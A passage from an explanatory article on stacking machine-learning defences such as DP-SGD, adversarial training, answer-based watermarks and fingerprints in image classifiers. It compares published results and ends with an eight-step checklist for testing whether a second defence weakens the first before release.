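The order of training also matters for differential privacy, because the guarantee holds only if DP-SGD covers every use of the private records, including the first. If a hospital adversarially trains a network on patients' scans and then runs DP-SGD on the same scans, the starting weights for DP-SGD already depend on every scan without any noise, so the final model has no finite ε for those patients.

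A network can be trained for both defences at once instead of one after the other. Szyller and Asokan found that this can fail, though using separate optimisers made one of their pairs work on two datasets. Duddu and colleagues also suggest alternating between the two defences every few passes through the data, but they did not test this, and it requires one party to hold the data for both. Joint or alternating training can prevent the network from forgetting the first defence, but it cannot remove a conflict between the two defences' goals.

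Another option is to reapply D1 after the second step. An owner could embed the watermark again after the client's training, much as McKinney and colleagues add a stored unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning. D1 is then the later step, so the developer has to check whether it weakens D2. Adi and colleagues' results suggest that a watermark added to a finished network may be less durable than one embedded from the start.

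### Defences outside the weights

Later training can't erase a defence that isn't stored in the model's weights. An owner who offers a classifier only through an online service can watermark its answers instead of its weights. A rival's copy trained on those answers then carries the watermark, so watermark accuracy is measured on the copy.

Duddu and colleagues added this watermark after adversarial training (their pair C9) and after DP-SGD (C31).

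| Defences | Measure | Clothing images | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the answers alone | Watermark accuracy | 100% | 78.10% ± 9.33 |
| Adversarial training, then the watermark (C9) | Watermark accuracy | 100% | 80.95% ± 7.13 |
| | Adversarial accuracy | 76.59% → 80.43% | 37.38% → 42.00% |
| DP-SGD, then the watermark (C31) | Watermark accuracy | 100% | 79.05% ± 3.81 |
| | Epsilon | 1.36 → 1.36 | 2.89 → 2.89 |

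The arrows compare the first defence alone with the pair, and neither pair shows a loss. In contrast, when the watermark was in the weights, joint training with DP-SGD suppressed it, and combining it with adversarial training reduced robustness. Moving the watermark out of the network is therefore the best-supported way to combine ownership protection with either DP-SGD or adversarial training on these datasets.

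Having the service mark the network's answers protects against a narrower threat, however. Anyone who licenses, downloads or steals the weights can run the network without the service, and its answers will carry no mark. This method would not help the company in our original example, which licensed its classifier to a client.

A fingerprint adds nothing to the weights, but it depends on traits of the model that later training can change. Dataset inference, for example, still gave a p-value below 0.05 after fine-tuning against backdoors and after pruning, but it failed after fairness training. An owner who relies on a fingerprint therefore needs to test it on fine-tuned copies of the model, and also on independent models, because fingerprinting has led to false accusations.

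### What no penalty can fix

Replay, penalties, projection and a change of order can keep both defences only if some set of weights in the network satisfies both. If none does, these methods can only change how the loss is divided between the two. In the two-weight example with the original L2, no values of a and b bring L1 below 0.1 and L2 below 0.3 at the same time, and a stronger penalty only lowers one loss while raising the other. The developer then has to use a larger network, accept a weaker defence, or replace one of the two with a method that works differently.

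It is hard to know when this point has been reached. Duddu and colleagues distinguish an empirical incompatibility, in which every setting they tried failed, from a fundamental one, which would have to be proved. For some of their conflicting pairs, they searched up to 36 settings and found none that worked, but they do not claim that none exists. The six CTDR results support this caution because a conflict that looks severe in ordinary training may disappear with a better-targeted constraint.

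A penalty that keeps the weights close to those of M1 doesn't preserve a privacy guarantee, because even a tiny difference can reveal private data. If a single weight differed only in its tenth decimal place, and that digit depended on one patient's scan, anyone who knew how to read it could learn something about the patient. Adding noise in later updates can't restore the guarantee by itself either, because a valid calculation of ε has to include the step that used the records without noise. The developer has to return to a saved copy of M1 and repeat the second step with public data or with DP-SGD. If the developer has already released M2, retraining won't protect the people whose records were used to train it.

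### Testing a sequence before release

Meng and colleagues' three-model comparison can serve as the core of a practical test. They also measure the second defence's gain, S₂(M1) − S₂(M2), where S₂ is the risk that D2 reduces. They start from M1 to exclude any reduction in S₂ that D1 had already made.

1. Save M0 and M1, along with D1's test material. Decide how large a loss is acceptable before seeing any result.
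2. Run the second step with several random seeds. Fine-tune other copies of M1 on unrelated data, with the same learning rate and number of steps, as controls.
3. Score every version on the same test examples for both defences and for ordinary accuracy. Run attacks afresh against each version.
4. Check that both gains are real. If D2 achieved nothing, D1's survival says little, as when a watermark outlasted pruning that had failed to remove the backdoor.
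5. Calculate the relative regression rate and report it with the underlying scores and their variation between runs.
6. For differential privacy, replace the score with a log of which records each step used, including for choosing settings, and how much noise it added.
7. If D1 has lost too much, compare D2 with the controls. Similar damage points to drift, so try replay, a weight penalty or a lower learning rate. If D2 does far more harm, try the reverse order, a different form of D1, or a defence outside the weights. If training for both from the start also fails, treat the pair as incompatible in that network.
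8. Repeat the test on the final model after every later update, including routine ones.
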